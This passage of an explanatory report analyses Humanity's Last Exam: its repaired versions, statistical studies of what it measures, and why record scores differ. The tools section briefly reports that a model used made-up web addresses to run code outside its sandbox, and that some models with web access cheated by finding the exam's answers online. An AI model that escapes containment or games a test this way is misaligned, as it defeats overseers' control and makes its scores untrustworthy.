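The difficulty filter could explain the higher scores even if the repairs are correct. Many of the questions with wrong answer keys may never have been hard, so repairing them produced ordinary expert questions of the kind the filter had mostly removed. The repaired exam would then be easier than HLE was supposed to be.

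A more worrying explanation is that models helped to write the new answer keys. In the second stage, one model proposed a correction after reading the old key and earlier models' answers, another chose among three candidate repairs or rejected them all, and a model then audited the result. If the models shared a mistake and it became the key, every similar model would gain a mark for it. This would also narrow the gap between strong and weak models, because many models can produce a shared answer.

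As precautions, Zhai and colleagues told the models to leave an answer blank if unsure, had human experts make the final decision, and did not accept agreement between models as proof. Most of the experts had a master's degree or a PhD in a relevant field. But an expert reading a model's fluent solution is in much the same position as HLE's first reviewers, who read fluent rationales from the question writers and approved many wrong answers. The paper doesn't name the models that helped in the first stage, calling them just "frontier multimodal solvers", so some may have been among those later tested.

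The published scores fit both explanations, and both may be partly true. Specialists could tell them apart by solving a sample of the repaired questions without seeing any model's answer. Until someone does that, the gain of 8 to 11.5 points is best read as an upper estimate of what these models lost to errors in the changed questions. Errors in the uncertain set could have lowered their scores further.

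Alibaba also had an interest in the result, since it makes Qwen3-Max-Thinking. There is no sign that the repairs favoured this model. Its gain on the changed questions was the fourth largest of seven, and it stayed in the middle of the table.

Calibration error also fell. GPT-5.2's went from 45% to 36% on the whole exam and from 63% to 28% on the changed questions. Some of the overconfidence measured on HLE therefore came from the exam marking confident, correct answers as wrong. However, the fall is weak evidence that the new keys are right. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the changed questions rose by 38 points, and if its confidence stayed the same, the gap between the two had to shrink by about that much, whatever the reason for the rise. Most of the overconfidence remained, and the seven models still had calibration errors of 32% to 63% on the repaired exam.

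FrontierMath allows a more direct check of whether harder problems contain more errors, because Epoch AI sorts its problems into tiers by difficulty. In the June 2026 update, Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five. In Tier 4, which contains research-level problems, it corrected 12 of 50 and removed seven. Counting both corrections and removals, about 43% of problems in the easier tiers had errors, compared with 38% in Tier 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Epoch AI removed 14% of Tier 4 problems and less than 2% of the others. Errors may be no more common in the hardest problems, but they seem harder to fix there, so a repaired exam can lose difficult material even when nobody intends to make it easier.

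### HLE-Rolling

HLE's organisers have been making their own repairs in HLE-Rolling. Scale Labs reports on its leaderboard page for the exam that the version of 17 September 2026 resulted from a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. It presents HLE-Rolling as a replacement that researchers can switch to "once frontier models begin to hit the noise ceiling" on the original.

If the organisers' error estimate is right, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 85%, because some answers in the key are wrong. The best score on their leaderboard is 30 points below that ceiling. For text-only chemistry and biology questions, the ceiling would be lower, at 71%, if FutureHouse is right that 29% of the answers are wrong. A model could score above the ceiling only by matching wrong answers in the key, and the easiest way to do that is to have seen them.

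The September version also replaced easy questions with harder ones from the private set, which pushes scores down while the corrections push them up. For example, suppose a model scores 55% on the original 2,500 questions, and corrections alone would raise this to 63%. The organisers then replace 200 easy questions, of which the model answers 90% correctly, with 200 hard ones, of which it answers 20% correctly. The model loses 180 correct answers and gains 40, so its score falls by 5.6 points to 57.4%. A reader who saw only 55% and 57.4% would wrongly conclude that the exam had changed little.

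The replacements may also bring back some of the errors that the corrections removed. Replacing questions that strong models can answer with ones they tend to fail is like applying the difficulty filter again, with stronger models than in 2024. How many errors return depends on how carefully experts checked the new questions before they were added. Moving questions into the public exam also shrinks the private set, which the organisers need to detect memorised answers.

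### HLE-Diamond

The third version, HLE-Diamond, is a much smaller set of 1,000 questions from CAIS and Scale AI, and the questions are not private. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its main index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. Artificial Analysis gives each model one attempt per question and no tools, and a judge model marks the answers.

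Artificial Analysis calls the set "refined", which could mean that the organisers chose questions for the accuracy of their answer keys, for their difficulty, or for both. Each selection method would bias the set differently. If the organisers kept questions that independent experts could answer, as GPQA's creators did for their own Diamond set, the keys would be more reliable, but the most specialised questions would tend to drop out. If they kept questions whose keys several models agreed with, the set would favour those models and similar ones. If they kept questions that current models fail, wrong keys would accumulate again. Without knowing the method, nobody can tell how much of the 68% is due to better keys and how much to easier questions. There is also no published error rate from which to calculate the set's noise ceiling.

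Diamond's even split between reasoning and knowledge questions also affects the total score. With no errors in the answer key, a model that answers 80% of reasoning questions and 50% of knowledge questions correctly would score 65% on Diamond, but 71% on an exam with 70% reasoning questions. Diamond's scores are also less precise because it has fewer questions. At the leading scores, the 95% margin of error is about ±2.9 points on Diamond's 1,000 questions, compared with ±1.9 on the full 2,500.

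### Scores from different versions

In August 2026, the highest score that Artificial Analysis listed for the original HLE was 55.5%. Two months later, the highest score on Diamond was 68%. This 12.5-point difference could come largely from the exam, because the questions, the balance of subjects and probably the error rate had changed along with the models. In HLE-Verified, repairs alone raised the scores of unchanged models by up to 11.5 points.

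Repairing faulty questions raises some models' scores more than others, so subtracting a fixed number of points from the newer scores would not make them comparable with the original ones. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points on HLE-Verified and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5, which cut the gap between them from 15.5 points to 11.8. A chart would show a gap of 4 points if it used Gemini's original score and DeepSeek's repaired score, and about 23 points if it used Gemini's repaired score and DeepSeek's original score.

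To compare scores on two versions of an exam, testers have to run the same models on both under the same conditions, as Zhai and colleagues did. The models should vary in strength, and testers have to repeat the comparison whenever the questions change. For HLE-Rolling, they have to record the version's date with each score. FrontierMath's second version has its own label, and Epoch AI keeps the first available, so readers can tell which problems a score refers to.

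## Statistical studies of what the questions measure

Even with a perfect answer key, an exam could measure something other than expertise. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have to infer things they can't observe directly, such as personality, from people's answers. Scale Labs describes HLE as a test of "depth of reasoning" and "breadth of knowledge" that gives a "precise measurement of model capability". Statistics can help check whether reasoning and knowledge behave like two abilities and how precise the measurement is.

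Makers of benchmarks often skip such checks. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from the leading machine learning and language processing conferences up to 2024, too early to include HLE. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, even though arguing that the design captured what users want was enough to count. 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate, since reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately.

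An exam has content validity if its questions cover the subject fairly. HLE's content validity is open to doubt because its organisers took questions from volunteers and kept those that models got wrong, rather than sampling expert knowledge systematically. Convergent and discriminant validity concern correlations with other tests. If an exam measures reasoning, models that do well on it should also do well on other reasoning tests (convergent validity), and their results should be less closely related to results on tests of something else (discriminant validity).

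### How item response theory works

A percentage score counts every question equally. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates the properties of each question along with the ability of each test-taker. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is its discrimination. Ability and difficulty share a scale with no natural units, and analysts often put zero at the average test-taker. A question's difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of getting it right. Discrimination is how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), which presents a dataset for education research, lists guessing, ambiguous wording and irrelevant complexity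 as common reasons for low discrimination.

Take a question with a difficulty of 0.4 and a discrimination of 1.5. A model with an ability of 0.4 has a 50% chance. For a model one unit stronger, the chance is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.5(1.4 - 0.4)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.5}} \approx 82\%$$

and for a model one unit weaker than 0.4 it is 18%. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the two chances would be 62% and 38%, and a correct answer would be much weaker evidence that a model was strong. Discrimination can even be negative if the key is wrong, because strong models may then lose the mark more often than weak ones.

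The information that a question provides about a model's ability is $a^2P(1-P)$. It is highest when the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, because a question that the model is almost sure to get right or wrong provides little information. The test information is the sum of the information from all the questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of that sum. The table shows this for the question above and for an exam of 100 questions like it.

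| Ability | Chance of a correct answer | Information from one question | Standard error with 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 18% | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 1.4 | 82% | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 2.4 | 95% | 0.10 | 0.31 |

An exam whose questions are similar in difficulty therefore works well only for a narrow range of models. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared repository of test results, compares GPQA Diamond with Wordle Arena, a set of word puzzles. The puzzles were harder and varied more in difficulty, so they should keep separating models for longer, while GPQA may quickly go from hard to saturated.

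### The Stanford study of HLE

In 2026, three Stanford students, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, applied this theory to HLE in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*. They gave 37 models the 513 multiple-choice questions that have no image. They kept the 29 models that gave usable answers to at least 95% of the questions, then dropped the 85 questions that none of those models got right, which left 428 questions.

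The researchers concluded that HLE measures one general reasoning ability, and that leaderboards should not present scores by subject as separate skills. They inferred this single ability, called a factor in statistics, from the way results rise and fall together. Their main evidence was a statistic called omega, which was 0.998, where 1 would mean that the total score reflects only the general factor. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in which models got which questions right, measured along the three main patterns in the data. The exam was most precise at an ability of −0.35 and lost precision above zero, where the strongest models are.

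The omega is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the students calculated it from a model that already assumes a single factor. They converted each question's discrimination into a loading, $\lambda = a/\sqrt{1+a^2}$, which is the correlation between the question and the general factor, and then used

$$\omega = \frac{\left(\sum \lambda\right)^2}{\left(\sum \lambda\right)^2 + \sum (1 - \lambda^2)}$$

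The formula divides the total score into the general factor and the quirks of individual questions. If all the chemistry questions drew on a skill that the others did not need, the formula would have no term for it. And because individual quirks largely cancel out over hundreds of questions, omega comes out close to 1 for almost any long exam. Suppose that half of the 428 questions have a loading of 0.8 and the other half have a loading of zero, because they measure something else entirely. Omega would still be

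$$\frac{(214 \times 0.8)^2}{(214 \times 0.8)^2 + 214 \times (1 - 0.8^2) + 214} \approx 0.99$$

The other checks do not depend on this formula, and they give the conclusion some support. Eight subject labels assigned to the 428 questions at random would explain about 1.6% of the variation on average, and the real labels explain only slightly more. The best evidence in the study comes from pairs of questions, which Sharma and colleagues compared after subtracting the correlation that the general factor predicted. Pairs from the same subject were no more alike than pairs from different subjects, with average leftover correlations of −0.462 and −0.466. But both numbers are far from zero, so the one-factor model greatly overestimated how closely the questions were related. The students attribute this to a known effect of calculating correlations from right-or-wrong answers, which they say affects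 both kinds of pair equally. It could also mean that the model fits poorly.

The students also estimated each model's ability separately in the four subjects with at least 50 questions. These estimates correlated with overall ability at 0.81 to 0.87, which the students call near-redundant. The correlation for mathematics, 0.81, leaves about a third of the variance unexplained, which could equally reflect a separate mathematical skill or noise. The overall ability estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.857 with the models' plain percentage scores, even though both came from the same answers.

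Guessing probably accounts for some of the noise. The average accuracy was 17%, while random guessing among five options would give 20%. This does not mean that the models were all guessing, because the difficulty filter had selected questions with tempting wrong options, and some questions have as many as 21 options. But many of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which obscure any pattern between subjects. The two-parameter model does not account for guessing, since it gives a very weak AI model almost no chance of answering correctly. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success.

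The sample also limits the result. The 428 questions are 17% of the exam, and they overrepresent biology and medicine (29%, compared with 11% of the full exam) and underrepresent mathematics (18%, compared with 41%). None requires a free-form answer, although about three-quarters of HLE's questions do. The eight excluded models were disproportionately reasoning models, which now set the records. The study gives reason not to read much into a model's separate chemistry or physics score, but it does not establish that HLE as a whole measures one thing.

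### Whether HLE loses precision at the top

The finding about precision concerns only about three of the 29 models, led by Claude Opus 4.7, because nine-tenths had an ability below −0.26. With so few strong models, questions that only strong models can answer are hard to identify with IRT. If only one of the three answers such a question correctly, along with a weak model that guessed, the question can appear to have low discrimination. The 85 dropped questions would have made little difference to the comparison of these 29 models, but those with correct answer keys could help to separate stronger models.

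The curve also depends heavily on the questions with the steepest slopes. The students capped discrimination at 5. At its peak, a question at the cap provides 11 times as much information as one with a discrimination of 1.5, but one unit away from the peak it provides only half as much as the other question does at the same distance. With 29 models, a question can reach the cap by chance if its few correct answers came from the models ranked highest. The curve peaks at −0.35, well below the median difficulty of 0.41, which suggests that a minority of steep questions determines where the peak falls.

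*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) offers some independent support for the general pattern. It applies IRT to a set of proof-writing tasks, most of which separated mid-tier models very well, while only a few did the same for the top tier. However, the best models now score about 55% on HLE, and a question provides the most information when a model has an even chance of answering it correctly. The exam still separates strong models well if they have roughly even chances on many questions, but it would do little more to separate them if they are nearly certain to get 55% right and the other 45% are hopeless, because of wrong answer keys or for other reasons. Repeated attempts at each question would show which case is closer to the truth.

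### Reasoning and knowledge in HLE-Diamond

Results on HLE-Diamond, the 1,000-question version, seem to contradict the idea of a single ability. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, while Opus scored 58% and Astra 50% on the knowledge questions. The whole four-point gap between their total scores comes from the knowledge half.

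A single ability can explain the large drop from reasoning to knowledge, because a one-factor model allows some questions to be harder than others. The knowledge questions may be harder for these models, or more of their answer keys may be wrong, which would lower both scores. A single ability cannot easily explain why the two models tie on reasoning but differ by eight points on knowledge. Two models of equal ability should have the same chance of answering any given question correctly, so a true tie on reasoning should come with a tie on knowledge.

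With 500 questions in each half, however, the evidence is borderline. The 95% margin of error on the eight-point gap in knowledge is about six points, so Opus probably is better on those questions. But the reasoning scores are uncertain too, and the margin on the difference between the two gaps is about eight points. The published scores could arise even if Opus were slightly stronger all round, with true scores of 80% on reasoning and 56% on knowledge, against 76% and 52% for Astra. Each published score would then be off by only two points, about the usual sampling error for 500 questions, though all four errors would have to be in the specific directions that produce this pattern. The real margins are probably somewhat smaller because both models answered the same questions. Artificial Analysis could calculate them from the individual answers.

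Even if the difference is real, comparing two models cannot show how many abilities the exam measures. Any two models will differ somewhere, because their makers trained them on different text and in different ways. To establish separate abilities, researchers would need to test many models and find that those with high reasoning scores for their overall level score high consistently across different sets of reasoning questions. They would also need to check the labels, since most reasoning questions in biology require facts too.

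The Stanford result and the Diamond split could both be right. The students compared subjects, and each subject contains questions of both kinds. A model with good recall and weaker reasoning could lose similar numbers of marks in chemistry, physics and mathematics, so its scores would look uniform across subjects.

### Studies across many benchmarks

Larger studies compare whole benchmarks rather than parts of one exam. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, the most direct test of whether reasoning and knowledge are separate. Models that ranked high on reasoning benchmarks ranked about as high on knowledge benchmarks as on other reasoning benchmarks.

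Desai and colleagues confirmed this with individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the results and predicted them twice, once assuming that each model has a single ability and once assuming that it has a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored the predictions for accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using separate abilities improved the score by an average of 0.016 when both benchmarks tested reasoning, and by only 0.011 when one tested reasoning and the other knowledge. The method can detect a real difference, since the improvement was 0.062 when tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were paired with tests of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones.

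In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, sharing a scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept did. Benchmarks marked by a judge model stood apart most clearly, while multiple-choice and exact-match tests were harder to tell apart. This is another reason not to extend the Stanford result to HLE's open questions, which a judge model marks. The effect of format may be smaller in HLE, though, because its judge only compares an answer with a key, whereas the judge in a refusal test has to assess how the model behaved.

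*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) included HLE itself among 12 benchmarks. Zhu took the scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026 and analysed the 96 model configurations that had all 12, counting each effort setting as a separate configuration. Only one factor passed a standard test, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than random data would. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared.

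He then adjusted the scores for release date and examined how strongly each benchmark was related to each of the three factors. The labels in the table are based on Zhu's descriptions. CritPt is a set of research-level physics problems.

| Benchmark | Agentic and practical work | Academic knowledge | Physics and hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
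| CritPt | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

GPQA and CritPt each belong almost entirely to one factor, while HLE is spread over all three. If that pattern is right, two models could reach the same HLE score with quite different strengths. The pattern is only suggestive, because no statistical rule supported extracting three factors. However, when Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and predicted it from the rest, the three factors did slightly better than a simple average for 11 of the 12 benchmarks. This held for the linear methods, which predicted the four work-related benchmarks best. Methods based on decision trees gave the opposite result on those four.

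Other studies also find one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it explains 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), it explains 90% among 19 models on five benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports a correlation of 0.04 between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge, but the minimum sample for a correlation was five models, so that number may mean very little. Zhu's survey of earlier work includes one study with three factors and another with eight. He attributes such differences partly to researchers' rules for deciding which factors to keep.

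### Why a mixed group of models can hide separate abilities

If a researcher gives a reading test and an arithmetic test to children aged 5 to 15, the scores will be strongly correlated, because older children are better at both. Among ten-year-olds alone, the correlation will be much weaker, and some good readers will be poor at arithmetic. The strong correlation across ages therefore does not show that reading and arithmetic are one skill.

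Model size plays a similar role to age, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026). Larger networks trained on more text do better at a wide range of tasks, so when analysts study small and large models together, the ability they extract is often just a proxy for size. Zhu reports that when Kearns adjusted a set of scores for size, the average correlation between the tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

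Developers no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu used release date instead. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the dominant factor. Adjusting for it cut that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the 95% interval for the change ran from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise.

The same problem affects the other studies. The Stanford students compared Claude Opus 4.7 with models as small as Mistral-7B. Desai and colleagues tested open models ranging from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and acknowledge that they did not adjust for general ability. A single factor describes such mixed groups well but is a poor guide to whether two leading models released in the same season have different strengths, which someone choosing between Opus 5.5 and Astra would want to know.

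To study what the questions measure, researchers need the individual answers of many models of similar strength. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing such data routinely. For HLE, Stanford's AIMS Lab has collected results for 19 systems on 1,792 questions, but 61% of the table is empty. Much of the data comes from Sup AI, whose own multi-model system has the highest average, at 52.2%. Two systems have an average of exactly zero. The averages are not directly comparable because the systems answered different questions. Item response theory (IRT) can compensate for such gaps, but only if the missing questions are not systematically harder or easier for a system than the ones it answered.

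## How to read a record score

HLE had no single best score in late 2026. Testers ran the exam under different conditions, and their top scores ranged from about 55% to 65%. The first row below comes from the Scale Labs leaderboard and the second from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*. The last two come from Anthropic's own tests of Claude Fable 5.1, described in the model's *System Card* (2026).

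| Tester | Model | Date | Tools | Questions | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale Labs | top entry | autumn 2026 | no | 2,500 | 54.8 |
| Artificial Analysis | Claude Opus 5.5 | autumn 2026 | no | 2,158 (no images) | 61.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | no | 2,500 | 60.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | yes | 2,500 | 65.0 |

Newer models can probably beat these figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matches or exceeds Fable 5.1 on many tests. Artificial Analysis put Opus 5.5 ahead by 2.3 points on HLE, and the same lead under Anthropic's conditions would give it a score of about 63% without tools. None of the rows covers Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*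 ranks the model first on its overall index, but that index now uses HLE-Diamond instead of the original exam.

### Tools

Anthropic has tested several models both with and without tools, so the effect of tools is fairly easy to see. The figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from a Hacker News post by be7a (2026), who copied them from Anthropic's April system card. The figures for Opus 4.8 come from All Things How, and the rest are from the September system card.

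| Model | Released in 2026 | No tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 40.0 | 53.1 | 13.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 |

Tools help stronger models less, partly because those models have fewer missed questions left to recover. But the gain is also a smaller share of the questions missed without tools, at 10% for Fable 5.1 compared with 22% for Opus 4.6. A larger share of the questions that a strong model misses have wrong answer keys, which no search can fix. Strong models may also have already learned much of what a search would find.

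Tools shrink the gaps between models. Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 4.3 points without tools and by 1.4 with them. Comparing a score with tools to one without can also reverse the ranking of two models. Opus 4.6 with tools scores higher than Opus 4.8 without them, although Opus 4.8 is clearly better under the same conditions.

"With tools" can also mean different things, even at one company. According to an online summary of Anthropic's April card, Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens per question, and software regularly condensed its earlier work to make room. In September, Anthropic capped Fable 5.1 at 1 million tokens without condensing. It also stopped models from opening web addresses they had made up, because in internal tests a model could use such addresses to run code outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Fable 5.1 scored 0.3 points more than Mythos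 Preview with a third of the token budget and a more limited browser.

A difference of 0.3 points is too small to mean much. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, a list of developers' own figures that the video-calling company last updated in July 2026, gives Fable 5 64.5%. Anthropic's September card gives the same model 63.8%, which is 0.7 points lower. Models with web access can also find the exam's answers online, and attempts to prevent this can change a score. Anthropic (2026) lowered the Opus 4.6 result from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detector found three more cases of cheating.

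### Questions with images

Artificial Analysis leaves out the image questions, and some developers do too because their models cannot read images. The Zoom list gives both full-exam and text-only scores for a few systems. Kimi K2.6 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 54.0% on the full exam in April 2026 and 55.5% on the text-only questions. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.5 Thinking, scored 50.2% and 51.8% in January. The gap was much wider for Grok 4 Heavy, which xAI released in July 2025. It scored 44.4% on the full exam and 50.7% on the text-only questions.

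The two scores together imply how a system did on the 342 image questions. For Kimi K2.6, the result is

$$\frac{0.540 \times 2{,}500 - 0.555 \times 2{,}158}{342} \approx 45\%$$

The same calculation for Grok 4 Heavy gives about 5%, assuming xAI ran both tests the same way. No fixed correction can therefore convert a text-only score into a full-exam score. If Opus 5.5 handles images about as well as Kimi does, its 61.4% from Artificial Analysis would be roughly 60% on the full exam.

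### Effort and repeated attempts

The effort setting can greatly affect a model's score. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its overall index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, while the average cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 29 points over the same range, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gained 20. The index combines nine tests, many of them long coding or office tasks, and HLE-Diamond counts for only a tenth of it, so these gains don't measure the effect on HLE alone.

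On HLE, the last step up in effort raises the score very little. Artificial Analysis reports 59.1% for Fable 5.1 at maximum effort and 58.7% one step below, and the gap for Opus 5 was about as small. More effort can lower a score if the test penalises unnecessary work. On FrontierCode, a programming test, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort because it made more unrequested changes at higher settings.

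Some developers also offer a version of a model that does much more work on each question. For example, Grok 4 Heavy runs several copies of Grok 4 in parallel and combines their results. Zoom lists full-exam scores for the standard and heavier versions of six models, all with tools.

| Model | Standard version (%) | Heavier version (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 38.6 | 44.4 (Heavy) | 5.8 |
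| GPT-5 | 35.2 | 42.0 (Pro) | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.5 | 50.0 (Pro) | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.1 | 58.7 (Pro) | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.2 | 57.2 (Pro) | 5.0 |
| Muse Spark | 50.4 | 58.4 (Contemplating) | 8.0 |

The heavier version scored between 4.5 and 8 points higher than the standard one, which is a larger gain than many new releases make over their predecessors. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were nearly tied in their standard versions, but a chart comparing GPT-5.4 Pro with standard GPT-5.5 would make OpenAI's newer model look 6.5 points worse. A heavier version still submits only one final answer per question, so its score can be labeled pass@1 even if the system made several attempts before submitting that answer.

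Anthropic's five attempts per question work differently, because the company averages the results. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly each time. Averaged over five attempts, the question adds about 0.4 of a mark, the same as a single attempt would on average. If one correct answer in five were enough, the chance of getting the mark would be

$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$$

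Averaging several attempts makes a score steadier without raising it, while counting only the best attempt can raise it a lot. If a report mentions only "five attempts", readers can't tell which method produced the score.

### Judges, refusals and who ran the test

The three testers in the first table use different judges. Scale Labs uses o3-mini, and Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6. Artificial Analysis has a model check each answer against the key, with a small tolerance for numbers. According to Anthropic's card, the choice of judge can shift scores on DRACO, a test of long research reports, by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems. The effect should be far smaller on HLE, because its answers are short. Testers could easily measure this effect by having two judges mark the same replies.

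Refusals are a newer complication. Claude Fable 5's safeguards block some questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and it can pass blocked questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this fallback occurred in about 8% of the tasks on its index, mostly science questions from exams including HLE. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE questions and scored 53%. If that score includes Opus 4.8's answers, and Opus 4.8 got about half of the refused questions right, as it does on the whole exam, then it earned about 4.5 of the 53 points. Counting the refusals as wrong would then leave Fable 5 with about 48.5%.

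The 61.4% for Opus 5.5 also comes from a run with a fallback. A model's makers can avoid this problem by testing a version with fewer safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained network, but Fable is more restricted. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of technical tasks, Mythos scored 61% and Fable 56%.

Developers' own HLE scores tend to be a little higher than independent ones. Anthropic reports 60.9% for Fable 5.1 without tools, compared with 59.1% from Artificial Analysis. For Opus 5 the figures are 56.6% and 54.9%. The true gaps are probably wider, since the independent scores leave out the image questions, which seem harder for most models.

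On tests other than HLE, Anthropic's scores for its own models aren't consistently higher than the public ones. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic measured 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5, while the public leaderboard lists 51.8% and 44.5%. On a related science test, the public figure was higher for Opus 5 and lower for Fable 5. Differences in judges, prompts and the treatment of refusals could explain the HLE gap just as well as bias by Anthropic.

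Independent scores can change too. On 24 July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 53% for Opus 5, in line with Fable 5. By August, the firm listed Opus 5 at 54.9% and Fable 5 at 55.5%. Neither model had a new version, and both scores rose by about two points, so a change in the test is a more likely explanation than chance.

The largest disagreement is over Claude Opus 4.6. LayerLens' *Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) gives it 18.6%, less than half of the 40.0% that Anthropic reported for the model without tools. Alibaba's researchers measured 39.0% on the original text-only questions when they prepared HLE-Verified, so Anthropic's figure looks sound. LayerLens, which sells model evaluations, may have run the model with little or no reasoning. It also reports eight failed prompts, far too few to explain the gap.

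### Sampling error

Scale Labs prints a margin of error next to each score, such as 54.80 ± 1.94. The margin estimates how much a model's score might vary if the exam used another 2,500 questions, assuming each set is a random sample from the same much larger pool of similar questions.

If a model has a 55% chance of answering a randomly chosen question correctly, its mark on that question is 1 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise. The variance of such a mark is 0.55 × 0.45. Averaging over 2,500 questions divides the variance by 2,500, and its square root is the standard error. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the margin is

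$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{2{,}500}} \approx 0.0195$$

or 1.95 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many questions.

Readers can also use the printed margins to estimate how many questions a model answered. Scale Labs says every model took all the public questions, but one entry reads 24.37 ± 1.81. With 2,500 questions, the margin would be about 1.68. A margin of 1.81 fits about 2,160 questions, and 526 correct answers out of 2,158 is exactly 24.37%, so this model almost certainly took the text-only version. The second-placed entry, at 46.50%, would need 1,162.5 correct answers out of 2,500, which is not a whole number. Its margin suggests about 2,390 questions.

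Running the same model again on the same questions usually changes the score by much less than the margin. Suppose a model always gets 1,250 of the 2,500 questions right, always gets 1,000 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 250. Its expected score is 55%. Only the 250 uncertain questions vary between runs, so 95% of runs would fall within about 0.6 points of 55%. Averaging five runs would reduce that to 0.3 points. The margin for the wider pool of questions would fall only from 1.95 to 1.87 points, because repeated attempts at the same questions provide no information about other questions.

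Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench-Science show the same effect. Fable 5.1 attempted 70 tasks ten times each. If those had been 700 independent results, the standard error would have been 1.9 points, but Anthropic puts it at 3.5 to 4.5 points. On two-thirds of the tasks, a given model succeeded either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time, so the choice of tasks mattered more than luck on any one attempt.

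Record scores still tend to be too high by chance, because a record is the highest of many scores. If a developer ran the model from the HLE example ten times and published the best result, that result would be about half a point too high on average.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Scale Labs uses its margins to rank models. It counts one model as better than another only if the lower end of the first model's range is above the upper end of the second's. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that beat it this way. The top entry is clearly first because its range starts at 52.86% and the next entry's ends at 48.50%. The next five entries, which score from 46.50% down to 44.32%, tie for second.

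This rule misses many real differences. Suppose model A scores 55% and model B 52%, each with a margin of about 1.95 points. Their ranges overlap, so the rule declares a tie. But both scores would rarely be off by the full margin in opposite directions at once. If the models had answered separate random sets of questions, the margin on the difference between them would be

$$\sqrt{1.95^2 + 1.96^2} \approx 2.8$$

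points, not the 3.9 that the rule requires. The three-point gap would already be larger than chance could easily explain.

In fact both models answered the same questions, which allows a sharper comparison. Suppose both got 1,075 questions right and both got 900 wrong. Those questions say nothing about which model is better. The models differed on the other 525, where only A was right on 300 and only B on 225. The difference is 75 questions, or 3.0 points, and its margin is

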